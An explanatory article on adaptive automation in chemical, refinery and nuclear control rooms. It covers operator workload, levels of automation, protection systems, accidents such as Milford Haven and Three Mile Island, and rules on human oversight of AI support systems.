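# Adaptive automation in process control rooms: when control should pass from the operator to the machine

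## What operators do in a plant upset, and what can be automated

In adaptive automation, the machine initiates changes in how work is divided between itself and the operator during operation. In a chemical plant, refinery or nuclear power station, a computer would take over some of the operator's tasks when the operator has too many of them or too little time, and hand them back afterwards. The debate about adaptive automation centres on abnormal events, or upsets, in which the plant departs from normal operation, the ordinary controllers do not correct the problem, and a person or another system must deal with it.

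Researchers have worked on the problem for decades, mostly with fairly simple machines. More recently they have begun to build AI support systems, which learn or reason from plant data to diagnose an upset, recommend actions or, if permitted, carry them out. Such a system could in principle do much of what an operator does in an upset, so the choice between operator and system is a practical matter.

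### The control room

A process plant is already highly automated. *Automation* (2003), a chapter in the US aviation regulator's (FAA) design standard, defines automation as any device that performs by itself a function that people used to carry out. The simplest example is the controller, a loop that measures one value, such as the pressure in a tank, compares it with a set point, and opens or closes a valve to reduce the difference. A large plant has hundreds of controllers.

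Some plants add software that coordinates many loops at once. *Shadow operator* (Yang, Shao and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the need for such software with the air separation plant of a steel company in Nanjing. When the steelworks needs 5 per cent more oxygen, the plant has 20 minutes to deliver it. An operator working by hand makes 80 to 100 adjustments in that time, one every 12 to 15 seconds.

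The alarm system compares measurements with preset limits and alerts the operator when one goes outside them. Operators need it because a plant has too many parameters for people to watch. The *Human-system Interface Style Guide for ACORN Control System* (2026), written for a particle accelerator, makes this point and warns that a badly designed alarm system can create more problems than it solves. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), says in *Why is alarm management an issue?* that every alarm should have a defined response and should sound early enough for the operator to carry it out before the plant's condition gets worse.

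The protection system is separate automatic equipment that shuts down or cools the plant, without anyone's approval, when a measured value crosses a fixed safety limit. Managers still prefer to avoid this, because a shutdown loses production and a restart carries its own risks. The operator therefore has to act between the alarm and the protection limit, an interval that can last from a minute or two to hours.

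### An upset step by step: Milford Haven, 1994

On the morning of 24 July 1994, an electrical storm disturbed several units at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales. Roughly five hours later, about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped from one of the units and exploded, injuring 26 people, none seriously. HSE's investigation report is still a standard reference on what operators face during an upset.

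To handle an upset, the operator must detect that something is wrong, diagnose the cause, decide what to do, act, and check that the action worked.

Everybody at Milford Haven knew that the plant was in trouble, but the operators missed the real danger. In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, the two operators received 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. Even if they had split the alarms perfectly, each would have had about five seconds to read an alarm, understand it, and make the defined response that HSE expects. This is an alarm flood, in which more alarms arrive in a short time than an operator can read and act on. Floods happen because the parts of a plant are connected, so one blocked pipe soon pushes the levels, flows and pressures in neighbouring parts past their limits too. The alarms that could have revealed the real danger came in among the rest.

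The cause was a closed outlet valve on a process vessel. Liquid was flowing into the vessel, while the control system indicated that the valve was open. An operator could have found the error by comparing the flow into the vessel with the flow out of it, but the screens made that hard. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* lists among the failings the excessive number of alarms and control panel graphics that gave no overview of the process. To diagnose the fault, the operators would have had to gather readings from several displays and remember them while a new alarm interrupted every few seconds.

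Without a diagnosis, the operators had little to base a decision on. HSE also lists attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down, though this is easier to judge afterwards than it was at the panel. Meanwhile, the vessel filled with liquid. Its pressure relief system opened, as it should, and sent the liquid towards the flare, where a refinery burns off unwanted gas. The flare system could not cope with so much liquid, and a pipe broke.

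Checking failed for the same reason as diagnosis. The valve's indicator gave a false reading to anyone who checked whether the valve had opened, and only the vessel's behaviour could have revealed the error.

In a plant upset, operators more often act late or not at all than take the wrong action, if the accident research that Yang and colleagues cite is representative. It attributes 40 per cent of the human errors in process accidents to no action, 31 per cent to delayed action, 24 per cent to action that made matters worse and 5 per cent to inefficient action. These figures are a reason to consider a machine that acts in time, but they do not show that the machine would have chosen the right action. At Milford Haven, a computer reading the same false valve signal would have started from the same error as the operators.

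### Workload, situation awareness and the out-of-the-loop problem

Three ideas from psychology recur in nearly every study of control rooms.

Workload is the demand a task makes on an operator relative to what the operator can give. Researchers mostly measure it by asking. The usual questionnaire is the Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, which Sandra Hart developed at NASA in the 1980s. The operator rates six things: mental demand, physical demand, temporal demand (time pressure), performance, effort and frustration. In the full version the operator also compares the six in pairs, fifteen comparisons in all, choosing each time the one that contributed more to the load. The number of times a scale wins is its weight *w*, and with *r* for its rating out of 100 the score is

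workload = (*w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + … + *w*₆*r*₆) / 15.

Suppose an operator, after an upset, rates time pressure at 90 with a weight of 5, mental demand at 80 with a weight of 4, effort at 70 with 3, performance at 40 with 2 (on this scale a high rating means poor performance), frustration at 60 with 1, and physical demand at 10 with 0. The weighted ratings add up to 1,120, and dividing by the total weight of 15 gives a score of about 75. Many experimenters skip the weights and average the ratings. Either way, the score is available only after the upset, too late to trigger a handover to the computer, so some researchers also record pulse, skin conductance and pupil size.

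Situation awareness means knowing the present state of the plant, what it means and what will happen next. One way to measure it is again a questionnaire, the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), which yields

awareness = understanding − (demand − supply),

where demand is the attention that the situation requires and supply is the attention that the operator has available. Hall, Boring and colleagues (2023), in *A Comparison of Three Types of Computer-Based Procedures*, use this formula with ratings on a seven-point scale. The weakness is plain enough. An operator who trusts a false valve indicator may rate their own understanding highly and be wrong. Other methods put questions about the plant to the operator during the task and score the answers, or time them. They come closer to what the operator actually knows, at the price of interrupting the work.

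The out-of-the-loop problem is that people perform more slowly or less well when they must resume a task that automation had been doing for them. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris gave people a navigation task with help from an expert system, a program that reasons from stored rules. They then made the program fail and measured how long people took to decide without it. Slower decisions were associated with lower situation awareness. They thought the most likely cause was the shift from actively working out the answer to passively receiving it. Loss of skill may add to the problem over months or years, but a short experiment cannot detect that.

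At the Nanjing plant, the coordinating software was changing the oxygen load when a key instrument began reading about 2.6 per cent below the true value. The software acted on the false reading and pushed the plant towards nitrogen blockage, a condition in which too much nitrogen upsets the separation of argon. The operators did not recognise that the software was behaving abnormally, and they switched it off only when the blockage indicator fell to 97 per cent and set off an alarm. Yang and colleagues call the manual operation that followed sluggish and inefficient. The indicator then fell below 92 per cent, the point at which production must stop. The episode lasted six hours and disrupted the steelworks downstream.

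A presentation by SA Technologies, Endsley's company, divides the out-of-the-loop problem into trouble detecting that a system has failed and trouble understanding the state it is in. The Nanjing operators seem to have had both, and also to have been slow at operating the plant by hand. Because this was a single incident with no comparison group, there is no way to tell how much faster operators with daily practice would have been.

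### Ten levels and four stages

A task's level of automation is how much of it a machine does, on a scale from fully manual to fully automatic. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remotely controlled undersea vehicles, introduced the ten-level scale that most people still cite. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) restated it in simpler words, which the table below follows.

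The levels mean little without a task, and a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol and air provides a good one. Methanol flows from a storage tank through a heater to the reactor (*Managing the unexpected*, 2025). Nitrogen fills the space above the liquid in the tank. As a pump draws methanol out, an automatic controller lets nitrogen in to keep the pressure up. In a scenario given to participants in *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024), this controller fails and the nitrogen stops, but the pump keeps running. The tank pressure drops, and if it drops far enough, air can enter and form a flammable mixture with the methanol vapour. The operator must set the nitrogen flow by hand, and slowing the pump gives the operator more time to do so.

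| Level | What the computer does | Restoring the tank's pressure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The operator reads the gauge, chooses a nitrogen flow and sets it |
| 2 | Offers all the options | The screen lists every available action, from opening the nitrogen valve to stopping the plant |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | The screen shows two: open the nitrogen valve, or slow the pump |
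| 4 | Suggests one option | The screen recommends a nitrogen flow, and the operator sets it or ignores it |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the operator approves | The operator presses "accept" and the computer moves the valve |
| 6 | Acts unless the operator vetoes in time | The valve opens after 30 seconds unless the operator presses "cancel" |
| 7 | Acts, then always reports | The valve opens and a message appears |
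| 8 | Acts, and reports only if asked | The operator learns of the change by opening a log |
| 9 | Acts, and reports only if its program calls for it | A message appears only if the pressure passed some limit |
| 10 | Acts without regard to the operator | The valve opens, with no message and no way to intervene |

At level 4 the computer works out what to do, but the plant doesn't change until the operator acts. At level 7 the computer acts first and then informs the operator. In an upset, the step from level 5 to level 6 may matter most, because an operator overloaded with alarms is likely to do nothing about the tank. If the operator does nothing, the valve stays shut at level 5 but opens at level 6.

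The scale has an obvious gap. It describes choosing, acting and reporting, and has almost nothing on noticing and understanding, where the Milford Haven operators came to grief. Parasuraman and colleagues therefore split a task into four stages and let each have its own level:

- Information acquisition: sensing the tank's pressure and the nitrogen flow, and bringing them to the operator's attention.
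- Information analysis: working out that the controller has failed, and predicting when the pressure will reach the danger point.
- Decision selection: choosing between more nitrogen and a slower pump, and choosing the amount.
- Action implementation: moving the valve.

These stages match the operator's detecting, diagnosing, deciding and acting. Checking has no stage of its own because it means acquiring and analysing information again after the action. A designer can use the stages to describe quite different machines. One might sense and diagnose almost everything but leave the operator to choose the action and move the valve, while another might only move the valve, very reliably, to the position the operator types in. Parasuraman and colleagues observe that automation changes human activity as well as replacing it, so to choose among such designs they would look first at how each affects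 the operator's workload, situation awareness, skill and complacency (the habit of trusting a machine without checking it).

Degree of automation combines the levels and stages into one measure. It rises when the machine does more within a stage or covers later stages. A system that diagnoses the failed controller and recommends a nitrogen flow has a higher degree than one that only diagnoses, and a system that also moves the valve has a higher degree still. The measure ranks systems more than it quantifies the differences between them. Even the ranking is unclear when one machine diagnoses very well but recommends nothing and another diagnoses poorly but still makes a recommendation, because the first does more within a stage while the second covers a later one. Experimenters still find the measure useful because they suspect that a higher degree helps while the machine works and hurts when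 it fails.

### Automation that changes during the event

Function allocation is the decision about which tasks the human does and which the machine does. Designers traditionally make it once, and the allocations described so far could stay fixed for the life of the plant. But control can also pass back and forth between the operator and the machine. The thesis *The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance* treats how much the computer does and how long it does it at a time as separate choices.

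With adaptive automation, the machine starts the change. In the tank, the computer might stay at level 4, recommending a flow, until it predicts that the pressure will reach the danger point within two minutes and detects that nobody has touched the valve. It then opens the valve itself. The trigger is the measured condition that makes the system change who does what, the take-over is the passing of control to the machine, and the hand-back is its return to the operator. With adaptable automation, the operator starts the change, perhaps by pressing a button that gives the computer control of the tank for ten minutes. The computer ends up controlling the tank in both cases, but an adaptable system depends on the operator noticing that help is needed and having a moment to ask for it, while an adaptive system depends on the trigger being right. Abbas and colleagues propose a trigger based on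 the operator, in which software looks for signs of a rising task load or predicts that the operator is about to fail, then offers to automate part of the recovery.

### Computerised procedures

Nuclear operators are expected to follow written procedures exactly, so much of their automation comes as computerised procedures, which display the operating procedure on a screen and may also check plant conditions and carry out steps. The 2022 edition of the standard IEEE 1786 recognises three types. Type I displays the instructions and little else. Type II adds live plant data, evaluates the logic of each step and links to the controls, which remain on a separate system. Type III has controls inside the procedure and can run sequences of steps by itself. The current edition is IEEE's *Recommended Practice for Human Factors Applications of Computerized Operating Procedure Systems* (2026).

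Type II automates the information-gathering stage and part of the analysis stage, and Type III extends into the action stage. Hall and colleagues randomly assigned 27 people, mostly interns at a US nuclear laboratory, to one of the three types of procedure on a simplified reactor simulator. Each person started up the reactor and dealt with a loss of feedwater, the water that feeds the steam generators. Workload fell as the procedures did more, from 5.8 on a ten-point scale with Type I to 5.1 with Type II and 4.7 with Type III. Although workload was lowest with Type III, the plant shut down least often with Type II, and the Type II group reported better situation awareness during startup than the Type III group.

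Hall and colleagues suggest that Type II may be the "sweet spot", but groups of eight to ten novices are weak evidence for that. Only one of the two scenarios, the loss of feedwater, was an upset. Workload again differed between the types in that scenario, but only one of the four performance measures from the simulator's log differed significantly, with people using Type III taking fewer actions than people using Type I. The experiment does give an example of workload and awareness changing separately, so a machine can reduce an operator's workload without leaving the operator better informed.

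### Five answers

Views on who should act in a plant upset fall into five groups. Some people would fix the division of work in advance, so that operators and designers know which tasks belong to the machine. Others would have an AI system diagnose and advise while the operator makes every decision, often citing the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's argument that people who seldom control a plant become less able to do so. Supporters of adaptive and adaptable automation would give the machine more control during the upset when the operator is overloaded or short of time, and return it later. Critics of levels of automation hold that human and machine have to work on the same problem together, and that designers should plan their cooperation instead of dividing up the tasks. Some engineers would let the machine run the plant, even during upsets, while people set its goals and limits.

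## The case for fixing in advance what the machine does

Safety engineers prefer to decide during plant design who will act in a dangerous upset. They work out which faults could do serious harm, assign the urgent protective actions to simple equipment that technicians can test, and do not change that assignment afterwards. Operators keep the work that can wait. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) tells its inspectors to expect this approach at nuclear sites. When a fault develops in less than about 30 minutes, safety systems should start automatically, without anyone needing to intervene. ONR's *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024) bases this on the premise that operators are most likely to err just after an event begins, when they are under stress, face a mass of alarms and do not yet know what is happening.

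On this view, if the division of work shifts during the event, the operator has one more thing to find out at the worst moment. A fixed division avoids that and lets engineers calculate beforehand how often the protection will fail.

### Sensors, votes and trips

A protection system consists of sensors, a logic unit and something that acts on the plant, such as a valve or a circuit breaker. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, use the example of a storage tank whose filling valve may open by mistake. A separate sensor measures the liquid level. When the level reaches a fixed limit, the logic closes a separate shut-off valve, an action engineers call a trip. The logic only compares the level with the limit and does not diagnose the cause, so the valve closes whether the fault was a broken controller or a typing error. A false valve signal like the one at Milford Haven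 would not affect a trip that depended only on liquid level.

A sensor can miss a real danger or signal one that does not exist. Designers therefore install several sensors and set the logic to act when a required number of them signal danger.

Suppose a sensor develops a dangerous hidden fault at a rate λ of 0.01 per year, and technicians test it once a year (*T* = 1). The chance that it has failed grows from zero just after a test to about λ*T* just before the next, so it averages λ*T*/2, or 0.005. If either of two sensors can trip the plant, protection is lost only when both have failed, and the average chance of that is (λ*T*)²/3. With two-out-of-three voting, any of three pairs of failures defeats the system, so the average chance is three times as high, (λ*T*)².

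| Arrangement | Average chance of missing a real danger | What one false signal does |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1 in 200 | Trips the plant |
| Either of two | 1 in 30,000 | Trips the plant |
| Both of two | 1 in 100 | Nothing |
| Two out of three | 1 in 10,000 | Nothing |

The trade magazine PTQ (2024) presents two-out-of-three voting as the arrangement for plants that want to limit both kinds of failure.

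These figures assume that sensors fail independently, but one careless technician can miscalibrate all three. In its *Frequently Asked Question*, exida, a company that certifies safety equipment, adds a term λ_C*T*/2 for faults with a shared cause, which occur at rate λ_C. If 5 per cent of the faults in the example are shared, the chance that two-out-of-three voting fails rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 3,000. Shared causes make up nearly three quarters of that chance, so adding more sensors of the same kind would hardly help.

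Engineers can also check such estimates against experience. *Westinghouse Reactor Protection System Executive Summary*, from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes a comparison of the risk models with operating records from 1984 to 1995. This is a large part of the appeal of simple equipment. It does one thing the same way every time, and technicians can test all of it. Nobody can fully test software that learns its responses from plant data.

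### Process plants: IEC 61511

Chemical plants and refineries follow IEC 61511, a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission that treats safety as a series of layers, each reducing the risk by some factor. The first edition (IEC, 2003) places the ordinary control system and its alarms in the innermost layer. Automatic safety functions and alarms to which an operator responds are further out, followed by evacuation and the emergency services. Each automatic function gets a safety integrity level from 1 to 4. A level 1 function may fail between one time in ten and one time in a hundred when the plant needs it, and each further level is ten times stricter.

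Suppose a neighbouring unit sends too much liquid to the storage tank once in ten years, and the company will tolerate an overflow once in 10,000 years. The layers together must reduce the risk by a factor of 1,000. An alarm on the ordinary control system, with an operator to answer it, can contribute a factor of less than 10, the limit IEC sets for control systems not built to its safety standards. The automatic function must therefore supply a factor of more than 100, which puts it at level 2. Three voting sensors and a single shut-off valve as reliable as one sensor would provide a factor of about 190, and nearly all of the remaining risk would come from the valve. If the control system itself caused the overfilling, its alarm might fail too, so the analyst could not safely count on the alarm at all.

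The standard also requires the layers to be separate, so that a failure of the ordinary control system cannot disable the safety functions. An operator normally has an emergency stop that works without the logic unit. After a trip, the plant stays in its safe state until a reset. Some protection still depends on people. If the safety system detects a dangerous fault in itself and an operator must open or close a valve in response, the alarm that prompts the operator counts as part of the safety system and must meet the same requirements. IEC's *Functional safety* (2016), the second edition, expanded the requirements for control systems that serve as a protection layer, and remains current with a 2017 amendment.

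### Thirty minutes to think

Nuclear regulators do not normally allow the safety analysis for a new reactor design to rely on operator action in roughly the first 30 minutes of an accident. The automatic systems must keep the plant safe for that long, which affects design decisions such as how much cooling water to provide. The Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association counts the 30 minutes from the initiating event, whereas Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) counts from when the control room learns that the plant needs protection. The International Atomic Energy Agency gives 30 minutes as an example for actions in the control room and 60 for actions elsewhere in the plant.

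ONR says the 30 minutes are a design principle and do not come from a study of how long operators need. The analyst must still compare the time available with the time required.

Suppose a crew needs 12 minutes to detect a fault, diagnose it and plan a response, and then 6 minutes to open some valves. Under the rule, the analyst must assume that the valve work starts no earlier than minute 30, so it ends at minute 36. If the valves must be open by minute 50, operators may do the job, with 14 minutes to spare. If they must be open by minute 25, the designer should automate the job, even though the crew would probably have finished by minute 18. If the crew needs 40 minutes before it can start on the valves, the rule adds no margin.

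In the meantime, the operators may start a safety system early or try to repair one that has failed. They should not be able to stop a system that is working correctly while the plant still needs it.

The American Nuclear Society's standard, ANSI/ANS-58.8, uses shorter times that depend on how rare the event is. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2014), in *A Study of Time Response for Safety-Related Operator Actions*, set out the times in the 1994 edition, where *n* is the number of separate manipulations:

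| Events per reactor per year | Minutes to diagnose | Minutes to act | Total for one manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 or more | 5 | 1 + *n* | 7 |
| 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 | 3 + *n* | 14 |
| 0.000001 to 0.01 | 20 | 5 + *n* | 26 |

Lee and colleagues, who work for a Korean plant designer, think a flat 30 minutes is too cautious. Korean analysts assume that a certain pipe leak continues for 30 minutes before anyone stops it, while the NRC allowed 10 minutes for the American design on which the Korean plants are based. The longer assumption makes the calculated consequences worse. The American times come from simulator measurements and cover 95 per cent of responses, which is real evidence, though crews in a simulator expect something to go wrong. The current edition of the American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2024) still sets criteria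 for calculating and validating such times. Both sides want the division of work settled at the design stage, but they differ on how much to trust operators early on.

NRC's *Item B-17* gives an idea of how risky it might be to rely on operators for early action. In 1982, NRC staff assumed failure rates of 1 in 10,000 for automatic safety controls, 1 in 100 for trained operators under the stress of the first phase, and 1 in 1,000 for the same operators later. These were working assumptions, and they reflect how engineers saw the matter three years after the accident that had shaped their thinking.

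### Three Mile Island, 1979

On 28 March 1979, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the pumps that fed water to a reactor's steam generators stopped. The reactor shut down automatically within seconds. A relief valve had opened on top of the pressurizer, the tank that keeps the cooling water under pressure. It should have closed again almost at once, but it stuck open, and cooling water began to escape. A light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close.

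About two minutes later, the pressure fell to a fixed limit and the emergency pumps started automatically, injecting 1,000 gallons a minute. According to the preliminary chronology in NRC's *Bulletin 79-05A* (1979), the operators then shut down one pump at about four and a half minutes and another at about ten and a half.

The operators did this because the water level in the pressurizer was rising. Normally this means that the reactor has plenty of water, and their training had taught them not to let the pressurizer fill up, because pressure then becomes hard to control. But steam was forming elsewhere in the system and pushing water into the pressurizer while the total amount of water fell. More than two hours passed before an operator closed a backup valve and stopped the leak. By then the core was overheating, and it suffered severe damage.

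The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, which reported that October, concluded that the core would have escaped damage, even with the valve stuck open, if the operators had not cut back the injection. Advocates of fixed protection could hardly get better evidence from one accident, because operators with a whole control room of instruments took only minutes to undo the correct response of equipment that compared one measurement with one limit. Another crew had made a similar mistake in 1977, when operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio interfered with the injection while a relief valve was stuck open and the pressurizer level was rising. Their reactor was at 9 per cent power and came to no serious harm, and nobody passed the lesson on to other plants.

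Eight days after the accident, the NRC told the owners of similar reactors to keep operators from overriding automatic safety actions. Once low pressure had started the injection, operators had to leave it running for at least 20 minutes and until the water was safely below boiling point. They could also stop it once the low-pressure pumps had taken over and conditions had been stable for 20 minutes. NRC's *Bulletin 79-06A* allowed an exception where continued operation would make the plant unsafe, so operators still had to use some judgement.

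Fixed automation also did harm that day, because the designers had got part of the division of work wrong when they set it in advance. Starting the injection did not seal the containment building, and an automatic pump sent radioactive water out of it, which became the main source of the radioactive gas that escaped from the site. At some reactors of another make, the injection would start automatically only if pressure and pressurizer level were both low, so it might never have started in an accident like this one, where the level was rising. NRC's *Review of Operational Errors and System Misalignments* records the instruction to let low pressure alone start it.

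At Three Mile Island the operators acted promptly but misunderstood the state of the plant. The accident therefore has little bearing on the case adaptive automation is meant for, in which the operator is too busy to act.

### Three objections

Protection systems sometimes act when there is no danger, and operators can get used to overriding them. According to NRC's *Issue 8*, emergency injection often started needlessly at American reactors, and operators usually stopped it within one to eight minutes. The NRC feared that they would come to do the same when the injection was needed. Even after Three Mile Island, operators at the Surry and Robinson plants stopped injections in less than two minutes, too fast for a thorough check. Robinson had written criteria for stopping, but its operators used them only after deciding that an injection was genuine, and they had no criteria for making that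 decision.

Safety engineers reply that a better fixed design would solve the problem. One plant owner proposed simpler starting signals, IEC 61511 requires designers to specify a maximum rate of false trips, and voting among sensors stops a single bad one from shutting down the plant. At reactors built by Combustion Engineering, unplanned trips fell significantly over the years the NRC studied. The engineers seem largely right, although in the sensor example, two-out-of-three voting misses a real danger three times as often as a system that either of two sensors can trip.

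Unforeseen events are a harder objection to answer. At the Salem plant in New Jersey, in February 1983, both breakers that should have shut down the reactor failed to open, twice in four days. NRC's *Issue 75* attributes the failures to poor maintenance of the same part in each breaker. Operators shut the reactor down by hand both times. *Situations Saved by the Human Operator when Automation Failed* (Lackman and Söderlund, 2013) describes two more cases. At Vandellós in Spain, in 1989, a turbine fire melted the compressed-air pipes that operated most of the valves, and staff turned valves by hand until they had restored the cooling system the next day. At Forsmark in Sweden, in 2006, a short circuit outside the plant kept two of four emergency generators from starting and blanked out instruments in the control room. Operators connected the generators after 22 minutes, though a safety analysis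 would not have counted on them to do anything that soon.

Lackman and Söderlund picked these events because operators had prevented worse outcomes. They reasonably argue that accident files are biased the other way, since a mishap that an operator prevents rarely produces a report. Safety engineers can accept this and still defend a fixed division of work between operator and machine. A designer had provided the handwheels at Vandellós for manual operation, and after Salem the NRC required a second automatic way of opening the breakers at reactors of that type. Software without power or instruments could not have taken over at Forsmark anyway. This defense depends on operators who still know the plant well enough to improvise. A Swedish nuclear plant that Lackman and Söderlund visited automates nearly all its safety functions but is reluctant to automate ordinary operation, so that its operators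 stay alert.

A protection system does nothing until some measurement reaches its limit, and many upsets are too slow or too mild to trigger it. Moving the limits closer to normal operation would catch more upsets but also cause more needless trips. Designers could instead automate more of the operator's work, an option the NRC considered. In 1982 its staff estimated that automating half of the operators' early actions and a fifth of the later ones would prevent about one core melt in 2.6 million reactor-years, at a cost of 72 million dollars. They warned that the balance of cost and benefit could be wrong by a factor of ten to a hundred. In 2000 the NRC closed the matter without new requirements, judging that better training, simulators and emergency procedures had dealt with the concern.

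The usual reply is that slow upsets are left to the operator by design. The International Atomic Energy Agency allows plants to rely on operators when prompt action is unnecessary, provided that they have enough time and adequate procedures. That rule is sound when there really is enough time, but the operators at Milford Haven had hours and still faced an alarm flood without having diagnosed the cause.

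## The case for AI that advises while the operator decides

An AI support system might have given the operators at Milford Haven the diagnosis they lacked. Many people who would welcome that help want the software only to monitor the plant, diagnose faults and recommend responses, while the operator makes every decision. In the methanol tank, the computer would diagnose the failed nitrogen controller and recommend a flow, and the operator would adjust the valve.

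Software can be wrong, and an operator who makes the decision has a chance to notice the error. Supporters of advisory AI also fear that operators who stop making decisions will lose the ability to make them, leaving nobody fit to take over when the software fails.

### Bainbridge's ironies

That fear owes much to the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, whose *Ironies of Automation* (1983) dealt mainly with process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Her central irony is that designers automate because they consider operators unreliable, then rely on operators for whatever they could not work out how to automate. Operators end up with an arbitrary collection of tasks and little support for them. These tasks usually include handling abnormal events, because those are the hardest to specify in advance.

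Operators also lose manual skill when they don't use it, so someone who has spent years watching a computer run the plant may control it like a beginner. Experienced operators move a process to a new level smoothly, with few adjustments, while inexperienced operators overshoot and make the output swing around the target. When the output swings, an out-of-practice operator can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or they have misjudged an adjustment, and each correction adds to their workload. Operators take over when something has already gone wrong, so they need more skill and a lighter workload than usual.

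Operators' knowledge of the plant fades too, because people remember what they use often and learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge doubted that classroom teaching could replace this experience. She reported a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have.

Even a skilled operator needs time to build up a picture of the plant. Operators who control by hand keep in mind predictions about the process and decisions about what they will do next. Some came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who must suddenly take over from a computer has had no such preparation, and must either act on very little information or lose time gathering more.

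Watching the automation isn't easy either. In experiments on vigilance, even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happened. Alarms help, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm system fails. Managers sometimes make operators keep a log to hold their attention, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If the computer decides faster than a person can and weighs more factors, the operator cannot check its decisions as it makes them.

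Some of her remedies agree with the case for fixed protection. Failures that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response, and where shutdown is simple and cheap, the plant should shut down automatically. For slower failures, she suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or giving them practice on a simulator. No simulator can reproduce a fault nobody has thought of, so she wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies instead of specific responses. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may need the greatest investment in training.

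The paper is a five-page argument based on other people's experiments and on observation of plants. It gives good reasons to expect operators to struggle when they take over, but it does not measure how much they struggle or test whether advising them but leaving them the decision would prevent it.

### Endsley's experiments

Endsley and Kiris tested part of this in the navigation experiment mentioned earlier, in which an expert system failed and people had to carry on without it. They compared five arrangements, which correspond roughly to levels 1, 4, 5, 6 and 10 on the ten-level scale. In order, people worked without help, saw the system's recommendations and chose for themselves, approved the system's choice before it took effect, had a chance to veto its choice, or had no say because the system was fully automatic.

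After the automation failed, people who had had no say in its decisions took longer to decide than people who had worked by hand throughout. The delay was smaller at intermediate levels of automation. People who had used the automation understood less of what the facts of the situation meant, though they were not much worse at reporting them. Endsley and Kiris blamed passivity, and people who still have to choose or approve an action keep working on the problem. But understanding also suffered at the intermediate levels, so leaving people with the decision only reduced the harm.

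Kaber and Endsley (1997) presented the argument to chemical engineers in *Out-of-the-loop performance problems and the use of intermediate levels of automation*. In a larger experiment, reported in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and Kaber gave 30 people a simulated control task at various levels of automation and made the automation fail several times. People recovered less well when the computer had been carrying out the actions, which favours leaving the action to the operator. However, performance was worse when person and computer worked out the options together than when either did so alone. This is a problem for the advisory view, because an operator who compares their own ideas with a computer's suggestions is doing much the same thing.

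In *From Here to Autonomy* (2017), Endsley named the general problem the automation conundrum. The more automation a system has, and the more reliable that automation is, the less likely the people overseeing it are to know what they need to know when they have to take over. Better software therefore doesn't solve the problem and may make it worse, since people have less reason to watch a machine that rarely fails. *Ironies of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) extended this to systems that learn. Endsley argued that such systems are harder to understand and their limits harder to recognise, and that fluent language makes it harder to judge how far to trust them.

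The conundrum also applies to AI that only advises. An operator who has accepted a thousand correct recommendations may be little better prepared for a wrong one than an operator who has watched the machine act correctly a thousand times.

### What official bodies ask for

The view has strong official support. In December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology is the computers and devices that run physical processes. The guidance lists support for operators' decisions among the possible uses of AI. The agencies advise plant owners to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a human is in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators become aware of them. They add that large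 language models, the technology behind chatbots, "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

The agencies share several of Bainbridge's worries. They warn that staff who depend on AI may lose manual skills and may miss a danger that the AI misses. They want plants to be able to fall back on conventional automation or manual control. The guidance is voluntary.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of systems that the Act classes as high-risk to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The person overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The article is also meant to keep overseers aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends. It does not require a person to approve every action, so a system that acts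 first and lets the operator stop it might comply.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but amendments that came into force in July moved the date for critical infrastructure to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Systems on the market by then will be exempt unless someone substantially modifies them, but those that public authorities use must comply by August 2030. AI built into certain products covered by EU safety law has until 2 August 2028.

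Many plants may fall outside the infrastructure rules. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) lists three conditions from the European Commission's draft guidelines: the AI must be a safety component, it must serve a utility (electricity, gas, heating or water), road traffic or digital infrastructure, and a separate EU law must class the operator as a critical entity. A power station could meet these conditions, but a formaldehyde plant probably could not. AI inside the formaldehyde plant's equipment might still come under the product rules.

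Advisory software is a borderline case for the high-risk class. Cuatrecasas, a law firm, reports the European Commission's view that classification depends on a system's intended purpose, and that involving a human does not take a system out of the high-risk class. Yet the Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of examples, classifies two very similar systems differently. Software that detects anomalies in an electricity grid is high-risk if it supports decisions about critical functions, such as shutdown procedures, but not if it detects them for an operator to check, because it then only enriches the operator's decision. A company that builds advisory software for plant upsets would struggle to tell from these examples which description fits its product.

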